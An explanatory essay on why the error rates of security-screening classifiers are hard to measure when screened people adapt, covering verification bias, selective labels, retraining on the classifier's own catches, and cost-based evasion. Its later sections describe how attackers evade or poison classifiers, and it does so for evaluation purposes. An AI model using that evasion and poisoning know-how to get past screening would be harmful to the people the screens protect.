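# Measuring the error rates of security-screening classifiers when the people screened adapt to them

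## What a screening classifier decides, and which of its errors can be counted

A screening classifier is an automated system that scores each person, object, file or message reaching a checkpoint, then either clears it or flags it for a closer look. Schools and stadiums use them to look for weapons, border agencies to look for drugs, and email providers to look for malicious attachments. A violation is anything the screen is meant to stop, such as a gun, a false identity or a malicious file.

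Anyone who buys, runs or regulates a screening classifier needs to know how often it is wrong, but its operating records are a poor guide. People with something to hide can learn how the classifier behaves and change what they carry or how they carry it. When that works, nobody at the checkpoint notices, and the log entry for someone carrying a gun looks the same as the entry for a harmless commuter.

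### From score to search

The classifier starts from measurements, such as the disturbance a metal object causes in an electromagnetic field, and reduces them to a score. A higher score means stronger evidence of a violation. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any case that scores at or above it and lets the rest through.

A flag leads to a search, usually by a person. In the summer of 2024, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) tried out walk-through weapon scanners in the subway, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv. Under the draft policy that the NYPD (2024) released for comment, officers take aside a rider who sets off an alert and search the area the system marks. The officer at the monitor must then tag the alert with its cause, so that someone can later count it as a catch or a false alarm. The final policy, the NYPD's *Electromagnetic Weapons Detection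 System* (2024), came with a revised screening procedure, so practice may have differed in the details.

Border scanning is similar but involves more human judgement. *Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps. A vehicle drives through an X-ray portal before it reaches the inspection booth. Officers in a command centre read the image, and if they see an anomaly, the officer at the booth sends the vehicle to secondary inspection, where other officers may bring dogs, unload the cargo or drill into the vehicle. The officers score the image by eye, but the outcome is still either clear or flag.

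### What the counts look like, and which ones go missing

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Lowering it catches more violations but also stops more harmless people. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of lie-detector screening for the US National Academies, describes the choice of threshold as a policy choice. It gives a hypothetical case in which 10,000 employees of a national laboratory, ten of them spies, take a test that catches 80 percent of spies.

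| | Spy (violation) | Not a spy (harmless) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 catches | 1,598 false alarms | 1,606 |
| Cleared | 2 misses | 8,392 correct clearances | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a violation that the classifier clears. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that it flags. The base rate is the share of screened cases that are violations. In this example it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The classifier clears 2 of the 10 violations, a miss rate of 20 percent, and flags 1,598 of the 9,990 harmless cases, a false alarm rate of 16 percent.

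Only about one flagged employee in 200 is a spy, mainly because the base rate is so low. If 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test at the same threshold, and half of them are guilty, then 4,000 of the 4,800 people it flags are guilty. The National Research Council also raised the threshold for the employees until the test flagged only 41 of them. Eight of the ten spies then got through, yet the share of correct verdicts rose from 84 percent to 99.5 percent. An "accuracy" figure that means the share of correct decisions is therefore nearly useless when violations are rare, since a machine that cleared everybody would score 99.9 percent.

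Searches let an operator fill in the top row of the table, but for the bottom row the operator knows only the total, 8,394 people cleared, because nobody examines people after they are cleared. The National Research Council makes the same point about airport X-rays. Staff open bags that look suspicious, which corrects false alarms, but "there is no corrective" for a dangerous object that the X-ray fails to reveal.

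This loss barely affects the false alarm rate. The operator can divide 1,598 by the number of people screened, minus the eight known spies, and still get 16 percent. But the operator can no longer calculate the miss rate. Eight catches are compatible with two misses (a miss rate of 20 percent), eight (50 percent) or 72 (90 percent), and even 72 misses would be less than one percent of the people cleared.

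Even the counts in the top row depend on how well officers search and on what counts as a violation. If an officer searches a flagged bag badly and overlooks the gun in it, the log records a correct flag as a false alarm. The National Research Council heard that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested in the US Department of Energy's polygraph programme had shown a suspicious response and then admitted minor security infractions. Some programme representatives counted all 85 as successes. But agency officials had repeatedly told the council that the programme was after serious breaches, and by that standard the 85 were false alarms. If minor infractions do count as violations, many of the people who passed were misses, because by most accounts nearly everyone with a clearance has committed at least one.

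### Three figures that all go by "miss rate"

Testers measure the *laboratory miss rate* on a prepared test set in which they know every violation. They send weapons through and count how many the classifier clears.

The *true miss rate* is the number of misses divided by the number of violations that reach the live screen, whether or not anyone ever discovers them. People usually want this figure.

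The *measured miss rate*, calculated from operating records, is the number of confirmed misses divided by the total number of catches and confirmed misses. A confirmed miss is one discovered later, for example through an arrest or an incident.

If there are C catches and M misses, and K of the misses come to light, the true miss rate is M/(C + M) and the measured one is K/(C + K). Since K cannot exceed M, the measured rate cannot exceed the true one as long as the catches are logged correctly. The two are equal only if every miss comes to light or there were no misses. In the table above, if neither of the two missed spies comes to light, the measured miss rate is zero. If one does, it is 1 out of 9, or 11 percent, while the true rate is 20 percent.

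A miss can be hard to confirm. Escalante and White (2026), in *Kalamazoo Public Schools*, report that a student brought a loaded gun to Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan in October 2026. Symonds (2026), in *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm*, reports that the district says the school's weapon detectors did not go off when the student walked through, while the student says they did. If the district is right, the gun is a confirmed miss. If the student is right, the gun is not a miss, because the classifier flagged it and the serious failure was that the people nearby did not act.

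In live operation, therefore, the true miss rate is often higher than the laboratory rate, while the measured miss rate is often lower. Suppose a classifier clears 20 out of 100 weapons in the laboratory. In service, after carriers have adapted, it clears 50 out of 100, and two of those 50 later come to light. The laboratory miss rate is 20 percent and the true rate in service is 50 percent. The measured rate is 2 out of 52, or just under 4 percent, because the agency can count only the 50 weapons it caught and the two misses it later discovered. An agency with only the laboratory figure and its own records would wrongly conclude that the classifier performs better in service than in the laboratory.

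The true error rate can rise even when nobody is trying to evade detection. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, certifies equipment before deploying it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that when the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of deployed units in 2015 and 2016, some explosives-trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners no longer met their detection requirements. TSA has since begun periodic reviews, but it cannot use live explosives or simulants in them, so it checks parts of the detection chain, such as image quality. As of February 2026, GAO had not yet assessed the latest results for body scanners and CT machines.

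Adaptation adds to the effects of wear. A laboratory test covers the concealment methods its designers thought to include, and the National Research Council warned that accuracy can look impressive because nobody has yet tried effective countermeasures. The true miss rate could still well be lower than the laboratory rate if most violations at a given checkpoint are forgotten pocket knives and the laboratory set consists of carefully hidden ones. The miss rate measured at the checkpoint is too low because most misses are never discovered.

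### The Evolv scanners in New York

The subway trial is a good example of an operational record because it is so short. Police reported 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, with 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. CBS News gives the same counts.

Police put the false alarm rate at 4.29 percent, which is the 118 false alarms divided by all scans. Strictly, the divisor should include only harmless riders, but there were so few finds that the difference is negligible. The 12 knives make the rate more uncertain, because police declined to say whether they were illegal blades or tools that riders may carry. If all 12 were permitted, the trial produced 130 false alarms (4.7 percent) and no catches.

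The miss rate for guns cannot be calculated from this record. The scanner caught no guns and none were reported as missed, so the measured rate is zero divided by zero. The published counts would be the same whether no scanned rider had a gun or three did and the scanner cleared them all. The Legal Aid Society called the programme "objectively a failure". One can argue that from the false alarms or the cost, but finding no guns is not evidence of failure or success.

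Police also did not report how many riders refused the scan. Under the draft policy, a rider could decline and stay out of the subway, so a person with a gun could leave and count as neither a catch nor a miss. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Status of NYPD's electromagnetic weapons detection systems* (2025), an NYPD official told the City Council that the pilot had ended and the scanners were not in use, so there will be no new data for now.

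The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a US research centre, tested the same product, Evolv Express, in a laboratory by sending known weapons through it. According to the centre's public report, the scanner scored 2.84 out of 3 and detected many types of gun every time. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes a private report in which the scanner scored only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, missing them in 42 percent of 24 walkthroughs. With only ten misses in 24, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent. If the scanner also missed 42 percent of knives in the subway, the 12 found there would suggest that it missed eight or nine others. Whether it did is unknown, since the subway knives may have been of other kinds and the machines may have run at a different sensitivity.

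Evolv's public claims were much stronger than that, and in November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the company over them. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. Its complaint cites a confirmed miss in October 2022, when a scanner at a New York school failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports from the court filing that staff then raised the sensitivity, which amounts to lowering the threshold, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but conceded that it would still miss some and would cause more false alarms.

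The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on how well the scanners work. On 5 December 2024 a judge signed the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), in which Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. Evolv may make claims about detection or false alarm rates only if it holds "competent and reliable evidence", meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The order sets no minimum detection rate. It also does not require the evidence to come from live use or from testers who try to get past the machine, so a sound laboratory miss rate might well satisfy it.

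### Border scanners and the measurement of uptime

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has received more than $2 billion since 2019 for its scanning programme. In 2015 it set three key performance parameters for the scanners, the term Department of Homeland Security guidance uses for a system's most important and non-negotiable requirements. The target for *operational availability* is that the machines are available for use 95 percent of the time. *Inspection rate* requires inspection of all high-risk commercial vehicles and cargo. *Examination* requires "100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and mail.

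GAO found in September 2025 that CBP reports availability, which averaged 90 percent in fiscal year 2024, but had neither clearly defined nor reported the other two parameters. Officials had no settled definition of "high-risk", and they told the auditors that they did not know what the examination parameter, written by their predecessors, meant or how to measure it.

CBP has some counts for flagged vehicles. In fiscal year 2024, scans taken before the inspection booth led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and over 15,000 of commercial ones. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the portals for passenger vehicles played a part in 48 seizures and those for commercial vehicles in 34. The periods don't match, so a precise ratio would be misleading, but there were clearly several hundred referrals per seizure. There is no such count for cleared vehicles. Most vehicles aren't scanned at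 all. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, reports that 8 percent of passenger vehicles and 27 percent of commercial ones were scanned in fiscal year 2024. Drugs in an unscanned vehicle are a gap in coverage and don't count toward the scanner's miss rate, true or measured.

GAO recommended that CBP define all its parameters and report on them. CBP responded in January 2026 by replacing inspection rate and examination with mean downtime and mean time between failures, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The dropped parameters would not have provided a miss rate, since both concern how much is inspected rather than what inspection misses. But all three parameters now describe whether the machines are running. A portal could meet all three by running all year without a fault, even if the officers reading its images cleared every truck carrying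 contraband.

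## Why the miss rate in operational records falls below the laboratory figure

To calculate a miss rate for its portals, CBP would need to count both the seizures that followed a scan and the drugs found later in vehicles the portal had cleared. The second count is much harder to complete, because somebody has to find the drugs, work out which crossing they came through and tell CBP.

That difficulty alone lowers the recorded miss rate below the laboratory figure, even if the classifier works just as well in service and no smuggler has adapted to it.

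### A polygraph that seems to catch 86 percent

Researchers who study the polygraph on real suspects mostly rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. The National Research Council used a hypothetical example to show how this could affect their results. In it, 300 guilty suspects in one city take the polygraph, and 200 fail while 100 pass. Because police and suspects both believe the polygraph works, 30 percent of those who fail later confess, compared with 10 percent of those who pass.

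| | Failed the polygraph | Passed | Total | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67 percent |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86 percent |

A study of the confessed cases would report that the polygraph catches 86 percent of guilty people and misses 14 percent, when it really catches 67 percent and misses 33 percent. If it really caught 80 percent, 78 suspects would confess and the study would report 92 percent.

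In both cases, the ratio of failures to passes is three times as high among guilty suspects who confess as among all guilty suspects, because a guilty suspect who fails is three times as likely to confess as one who passes. The ratio rises from two to six with the weaker polygraph and from four to twelve with the better one.

In general, let *d* be the share of catches that somebody confirms and *c* the share of misses that come to light. Then

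measured ratio of misses to catches = (*c*/*d*) × true ratio of misses to catches.

At a checkpoint, *d* is close to 1 because a search follows every flag, so the gap between the measured and true ratios depends almost entirely on *c*. If one miss in 20 comes to light, the measured ratio is about a twentieth of the true one.

### How large the error is in practice

The National Research Council used hypothetical confession rates in its example, so the example shows the direction of the error but not its size. Polygraph researchers disagree sharply about the size.

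Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, argues that using confessions to establish guilt greatly inflates estimates of the polygraph's accuracy. Police interrogate suspects who fail the test, and some confess. A guilty suspect who passes has no reason to confess, so the guilty people in a confession study are the ones the examiner got right. Such a study would find an accuracy near 100 percent almost regardless of how good the polygraph was.

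Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) give the most thorough defence of the field results in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They pooled 138 sets of results on the type of polygraph that police use most. The correlation between the verdict and the truth, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.76 in the field studies and 0.64 in the experiments. Honts and colleagues conclude that the polygraph works much the same way in both settings, and that experiments if anything understate its accuracy because volunteers have less at stake.

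But the confession problem would also produce a higher score in the field. Looking only at the experiments helps separate the two explanations, because the researchers assigned the guilty role and so knew the truth. If stakes matter a lot, accuracy should rise with them there too. It rose from 0.61 when volunteers had nothing to gain to 0.66 when they did, a difference that could be chance. The bigger increase is between the experiments with a reward and the field studies, where confessions also replace known guilt. The fear of prison may well raise accuracy more than a small reward does, so this doesn't refute the defence, but it does mean that the field score can't count as evidence against inflation.

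Honts and colleagues draw a better argument from two field studies that did not rely on confessions. These tested pairs of people who had given contradictory accounts, so one of them had to be lying. If each verdict is right with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, then one person will pass and the other fail with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². A researcher can count these split pairs and solve for *a* without learning who lied. For example, if 68 percent of pairs split, the polygraph is right 80 percent of the time. The two studies scored 0.72 and 0.80, while the field studies averaged 0.71. If confessions inflated the field scores much, the paired studies should have scored lower.

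Two studies aren't many, though, and the calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. An examiner who has just failed one member of a pair has reason to expect the other to be truthful. If that expectation influences the second verdict, more pairs will have one member fail and the other pass, and the polygraph will look more accurate than it is. Ben‐Shakhar and Iacono (2021), in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*, argue that the paired method's estimates are untrustworthy. Ginton, who invented the method, had already argued in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020) that they had misunderstood the data.

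The most direct test used US Army cases from the 1990s. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, compared 177 guilty suspects who confessed with 61 who never did but whose guilt was established by other evidence, such as a urine test or a surveillance tape. They rescored all the charts by computer. If confessors are the easy cases, their charts should look more deceptive, but the scores did not differ significantly. The published test statistics imply that the computer detected 135 of the 177 confessors (76 percent) and 47 of the 61 others (77 percent), counting inconclusive results as failures. That is well short of the near-perfect accuracy that Iacono's argument predicts, although the inconclusive results account for part of the gap.

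This is good evidence that using confessions to confirm guilt did little harm in that programme. It is weaker evidence about misses, because both groups consist of guilty people who were eventually identified. Army examiners passed 884 people during the study period, and nobody knows how many of them were guilty. If investigators worked harder on suspects who had failed, both routes to confirmation would make the polygraph look more accurate than it was, and the two groups would still look alike. Krapohl and colleagues say the Army ran its other investigations alongside the polygraph, which should have made this less of a problem there than elsewhere.

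In a Canadian study, Iacono and a colleague chose cases in which no confession had followed the polygraph, then looked for evidence that turned up later. The polygraph was right for only 57 percent of innocent suspects. Iacono says they could not estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because police generally stopped investigating once somebody had failed the test. Krapohl and colleagues nevertheless cite the same study as finding 98 percent accuracy for guilty suspects.

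The inflation in police work therefore remains unsettled, and in the Army's case it may have been small. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a review by Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, concludes that the polygraph's error rate is still unknown. Misses by an airport or subway scanner are harder to discover than those in any of these polygraph programmes, because a detective may keep investigating a guilty suspect who passes a polygraph, while nobody is investigating a commuter whom the scanner has cleared.

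### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A clinic gives every patient a cheap test but gives a definitive one, such as a biopsy, mainly to those who test positive. Researchers who judge the cheap test only on patients who had a biopsy will underestimate how often it misses disease.

The clinic can correct the error exactly if it chooses patients for biopsy based only on the result of the cheap test. Suppose it biopsies every patient who tests positive and a random tenth of those who test negative. Each sick patient it finds in that tenth then represents ten sick patients who tested negative. The same correction works in the polygraph example. If researchers knew that guilty people who pass confess 10 percent of the time, the ten confessions in that column would represent 100 guilty suspects.

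The clinic knows the one-in-ten figure because it ordered the biopsies, including those that found nothing. A checkpoint has no such figure because it learns of its misses through arrests and stabbings, and nobody keeps a list of cleared people who were later checked and found harmless. With three confirmed misses, the actual number could be 60 or 6,000.

Some medical datasets contain a further error because they record untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give the example of women, who get too few tests for heart disease. A model trained on these records may recommend even fewer tests for them. Recording every cleared bag as "no threat" introduces the same error into a security log.

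Machine learning researchers usually call this problem selective labels. A label is the true answer for a case, and it is selective when an earlier decision determines whether anybody learns it. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025) explain in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. As the data grow, the error rate among labelled cases converges to the true rate for the kind of cases that get labelled, which generally differs from the rate among all cases. A tight confidence interval around a measured miss rate can therefore be badly misleading, because it accounts only for sampling error.

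Chen and colleagues also study when the missing information can be recovered. Suppose several judges decide on bail, some stricter than others, and defendants are assigned to them at random. A defendant whom a strict judge detained might have gone free under a lenient one, so the lenient judge's cases provide some information about the strict judge's. This information gives a range for the error rate. Getting an exact figure requires a further assumption about factors that the data don't contain, and Chen and colleagues consider that assumption too strong.

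A checkpoint could do something similar by randomly assigning travellers to two lanes, one more sensitive than the other. The extra weapons found in the more sensitive lane would indicate what the other lane was missing. But neither lane would detect weapons that score below both thresholds.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) focuses on this kind of blind spot. Standard corrections require every type of case to have some chance of getting a label. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases any of them, the data contain nothing about how such defendants behave on release, and a model can only extrapolate from other defendants. The results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) are likewise exact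 only if every type of case has some chance of getting a label and, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the label is missing is unrelated to the true answer.

When a screening classifier uses a fixed threshold, operators search every case that scores at or above it and none that score below. Reweighting the records cannot correct for this, because they contain no searched cases from below the threshold to weight more heavily. Operators have to create some by searching a sample of cleared cases, as *PinSieve* (2026) describes for a system that checks the quality of online content.

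### What adaptation adds

Suppose that 1,000 violations reach a screen in a year and that the violators make no attempt to evade the classifier. It misses 10 percent of the violations, as it did in the laboratory, and 5 percent of the misses come to light. The records then show 900 catches and five misses, while the other 95 misses go unrecorded. The measured miss rate is 5/905, or 0.55 percent, about one-eighteenth of the true rate.

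Then 400 of the violators learn to evade the classifier. Ninety percent of them, or 360, get through, and nobody ever discovers them. The other 600 carry on as before, with 540 catches and 60 misses, three of them confirmed. The totals are now 580 catches and 420 misses, so the true miss rate has risen from 10 to 42 percent. The measured rate has fallen slightly, to 3/583, or 0.51 percent. Catches have dropped by more than a third, but an agency might attribute the drop to deterrence.

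This result depends on the secrecy of the evaders, and the dependence is easy to work out. Write *r* for confirmed misses divided by catches. The measured miss rate equals *r*/(1 + *r*), so it goes up when *r* goes up and down when *r* goes down. If the ordinary violators account for *C*₀ catches and *K*₀ confirmed misses, and the evaders for *C*₁ and *K*₁, then

*r* = (*K*₀ + *K*₁)/(*C*₀ + *C*₁).

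This is an average of the two groups' own ratios, weighted by their catches, so it lies between them. Before anybody adapted, everyone had the ordinary ratio. Adaptation therefore lowers the measured miss rate only if

*K*₁/*C*₁ < *K*₀/*C*₀,

which means that evaders produce fewer confirmed misses per catch than other violators do. If they produce more, the measured rate rises.

In the example, the ordinary violators produce one confirmed miss for every 180 catches, and the evaders produce 40 catches and no confirmed misses. The measured rate falls because the 40 evaders who fail add catches to the record, while the 360 who succeed add nothing. If evasion always worked and nobody found out, the measured rate would stay at 0.55 percent.

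| Situation | Catches | Misses | Confirmed misses | True miss rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody evades | 900 | 100 | 5 | 10% | 0.55% |
| 400 evade, 360 get through, none come to light | 580 | 420 | 3 | 42% | 0.51% |
| The same, but one evader comes to light | 580 | 420 | 4 | 42% | 0.68% |
| The same, but 5 percent of successful evaders come to light | 580 | 420 | 21 | 42% | 3.5% |
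| 400 evade, all get through, none come to light | 540 | 460 | 3 | 46% | 0.55% |

Discovering just one of the 360 is enough to raise the measured rate above its starting value. Evaders are missed nine times for every time they are caught, while ordinary violators are missed once for every nine times they are caught. The measured rate therefore falls only if an evader's miss is less than 1/81 as likely to be discovered as an ordinary violator's. Here, an ordinary violator's miss has a one in 20 chance of being discovered, so the chance for an evader's miss must be below about one in 1,620.

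The measured rate therefore falls only under rather special conditions. A fall is most plausible for smuggling or a false identity, where success leaves no victim to report it and the people involved have good reason to keep quiet. If students learn to get knives past a school scanner, a stabbing will probably expose some of them, and the measured rate will rise. Even then it will be much too low. If 5 percent of the successful evaders are discovered, the measured rate rises more than sixfold, to 3.5 percent. An agency might well raise the alarm at that increase, but the new rate is still only a twelfth of the true rate and about a third of the laboratory figure.

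The formula also assumes that the ordinary violators' ratio stays constant. If investigators get worse at tracing misses, or the agency stops recording them, the measured miss rate will fall even if no one adapts.

### A floor with almost no ceiling

If the agency logs its catches correctly, the measured miss rate is a lower bound on the true rate. The records alone give no useful upper bound, because in principle every cleared case could be a miss.

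The New York subway trial, with its 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms and 12 knives, illustrates how wide the gap between the floor and ceiling on the miss rate can be. If all 12 knives were illegal and no missed knife has come to light, the floor is zero. The scanners raised no alarm in the other 2,619 scans, and if every one of those riders had carried an illegal knife, the miss rate would have been 99.5 percent. Nobody believes that, because of what people know about New Yorkers, but that knowledge isn't in the scanner's records. Any sensible ceiling has to draw on such outside knowledge.

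Statisticians can get a single number from such data by making an assumption. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) correctly treats an unconfirmed case as unlabelled rather than innocent. It then estimates how much fraud goes unrecorded by assuming that every fraud has the same chance of escaping confirmation, whoever commits it. That assumption may be tolerable when the people concerned don't know how the detection works, but adaptive attackers break it because they try to have a better chance of escaping than everyone else.

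Because the measured miss rate is a floor, it is still informative when it exceeds the laboratory rate. Suppose the laboratory rate is 10 percent and the measured rate is 12. If there are enough cases to rule out chance, the laboratory figure can't apply to the violations now reaching the screen. In the example with 420 misses, though, 65 of them would have to be discovered before the measured rate passed 10 percent. One would expect a measured rate below the laboratory rate whether the classifier is doing well or very badly.

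### Test sets built from past catches

Laboratory miss rates can also be too low if the test set comes from operations. Testers can easily buy guns, but they cannot invent a realistic sample of malware or fraud, so developers collect examples that somebody has already detected. Violations that nobody detected are therefore missing from the test set, as they are from operational records.

A classifier tested only on violations it had already caught would have a measured miss rate of zero, because the test would include none that it missed. Testing a new version on the same cases measures how often it agrees with the old one. If the resulting miss rate roughly matches another low measured miss rate, the match is not reassuring, because both figures leave out the same violations.

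Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe how this works in a large public malware dataset. They took files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products. Using the results of a later scan, they labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign if none did at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the rest. The wait gives the products time to learn to detect new malware. But malware that they all still miss is labeled benign, so a classifier that correctly flagged it would be recorded as raising a false alarm.

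Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first and at least five detected later. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the classifier released with the dataset detects 94.48 percent of malware in the ordinary test set, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and substantially less in the challenge set. The ordinary test alone would therefore suggest a miss rate of about 5.5 percent. The challenge set is an improvement, but it includes only malware that was eventually detected, so malware that nobody has yet recognised could be even harder to detect.

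AI systems that build their own classifiers can make the same mistake. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks for AI agents, the agent must find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled a courier a thief if the company's automated risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. It trained several models on those labels and reached a score of 0.932, which means it ranked a courier labelled a thief above one labelled honest about 93 percent of the time. The score measures agreement with earlier decisions, and a thief whom neither the engine nor staff had caught counted as honest. The prompt had recommended these labels, however, and GPT-6 Astra called them proxies in the note it filed.

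### Retraining on the system's own catches

An agency can raise its classifier's true miss rate by retraining the classifier on its own screening records. Suppose the classifier screens 500 guns and 500 knives in a year and flags 90 percent of the guns and half of the knives. The agency then retrains it on that year's records, labeling flagged weapons as violations and everything cleared as harmless. For simplicity, assume that no harmless object looks like either weapon.

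The training data now contain 450 guns marked as violations and 50 marked as harmless, along with 250 knives marked as violations and 250 marked as harmless. The classifier learns from these labels to give a gun a score of 0.9 and a knife 0.5. With the threshold at 0.6, it flags every gun and clears every knife. The true miss rate has risen from 30 to 50 percent, even though violators have not changed their behavior.

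If the agency keeps its old catches as a test set, it will see that the retrained classifier clears 250 of the 700 weapons. If it replaces them with the latest year's catches, the test set will contain 500 guns and no knives, and the laboratory miss rate will be zero.

Leaving cleared cases out of the training data avoids the mistake of marking them harmless, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study classifiers whose use changes how people behave. Earlier research had found that an operator who keeps retraining such a classifier on fresh data will reach a stable version if people don't react too strongly and the operator sees every label. Valdrighi and colleagues ask what happens when the operator sees labels only for cases above a threshold.

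They prove that one round of retraining can then produce a result as far from the correct one as the model allows, even if nobody adapts to the classifier. In security terms, every case in their example is a violation, but there are two kinds. The classifier gives low scores to one kind, which makes up 90 percent of cases, and high scores to the other 10 percent. The operator searches only the high scorers, finds a violation every time, and retrains the classifier to be as confident as possible in its existing ranking. This lowers the scores of the other 90 percent even further. Retraining with labels for every case would have given both kinds the same score, right at the threshold, and the classifier would have flagged everything.

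Valdrighi and colleagues built this example to be as bad as possible, so it gives little evidence of how far an ordinary retraining run goes wrong. In their lending simulation, a method that assumes the worst about the unseen labels, within known limits, did nearly as well as one with access to every label. But the method needs those limits as input, and the operator may not know them when attackers are adapting.

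Insurers have the same difficulty with claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that an insurer learns about fraud only in the claims it investigates. If it always picks the claims that its model flags as suspicious, it may never learn to recognise a new kind of fraud. The paper proposes investigating suspicious claims most often but giving every claim some chance of selection. Otherwise, a fraudster who found a type of claim that the model rates as low-risk would escape detection for as long as the insurer retrained only on the fraud it had caught.

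## How people who know about a classifier evade it

To evade a screening classifier, a person has to know about a weakness in it and be able to exploit that weakness without losing what they hoped to gain. For example, a fraudster might know that an insurer's model rates one type of claim as low-risk, but they must also be able to disguise the fraud as that type and still get the payout. The same classifier can miss 10 percent of violations from one opponent and 90 percent from another, so an evaluator should write down what the opponent knows and can do before running any test.

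### Describing the opponent

Developers usually estimate a classifier's error rate by testing it on data they collected and set aside. That works as long as the cases the classifier handles in use resemble those data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that an adaptive attacker breaks this assumption, and that designers can't predict how many attacks will come or of what kind. They recommend instead that designers describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, and then simulate specific attacks.

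Attackers usually want to get violations cleared, either one in particular or as many as possible. But some want to cause false alarms, which keep legitimate users out and might lead an operator to raise the threshold. Others want to extract confidential information, such as an enrolled user's biometric data.

An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features that the classifier reads, the type of algorithm, its exact parameters, and any feedback from submitting a case. The attacker's capability covers which features they can change, how far, and in how many cases. The violation must still work after the change, so a smuggled knife, for example, must still cut. Biggio and colleagues assume that a rational attacker's strategy is to pick whichever change best serves the goal within these limits.

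For a school weapon scanner, the evaluator might describe the attacker as a student who wants to bring in one knife. The student has seen which bags set off alerts but doesn't know the threshold, and can choose the knife and how to carry it but can't tamper with the scanner. If the evaluator assumed that the student knew everything about the scanner, the measured miss rate would probably be higher. Both rates could be correct, so a miss rate under attack is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

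The description should also state whether the attacker can influence the training data. Most evasion changes only the cases the classifier receives, but an attacker who can add cases to the training data can change the classifier itself. Retraining on live cases makes this easier. In the earlier retraining example, the classifier stopped flagging knives by accident, but an attacker could try to cause the same failure deliberately. Rerunning the original laboratory test might expose such tampering if the damage is broad. It won't expose evasion, because an unchanged classifier will score the old test cases exactly as before. The rest of this section covers attacks on a classifier that is already trained.

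Biggio and colleagues treat the violations in service as a mixture of altered and unaltered ones, and assume that the unaltered ones still resemble the original data. If people have altered a share *q* of the violations, and the classifier misses a share *m*₁ of those and *m*₀ of the rest, then

true miss rate = *q* × *m*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *m*₀.

For the earlier example with 400 evaders among 1,000 violators, this gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42 percent. An ordinary laboratory test estimates *m*₀, and a simulated attack can estimate *m*₁. Neither estimates *q*, which depends on how many people find evasion worth the trouble.

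### When evasion is worth the cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model that decision as a game. The operator publishes a classifier *f*, where *f*(*x*) is +1 if the classifier clears a case with features *x* and −1 if it flags it. A person with features *x* can change them to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), and chooses *x′* to make

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

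as large as possible. Somebody whom the classifier would clear anyway changes nothing. For somebody it would flag, getting cleared raises *f* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so that person makes the cheapest change that works if it costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put.

Suppose a classifier gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and flags everything at 60 or above. Being cleared is worth $1,000 to a smuggler, and lowering the score costs $50 a point. (In Hardt and colleagues' units, being cleared is worth 2 and each point costs 0.1.) A smuggler will take off up to 19 points, for $950, but not 20, because that would cost the full $1,000. To be cleared, a smuggler needs a score of 59 or less, so the smugglers who evade are those who start between 60 and 78.

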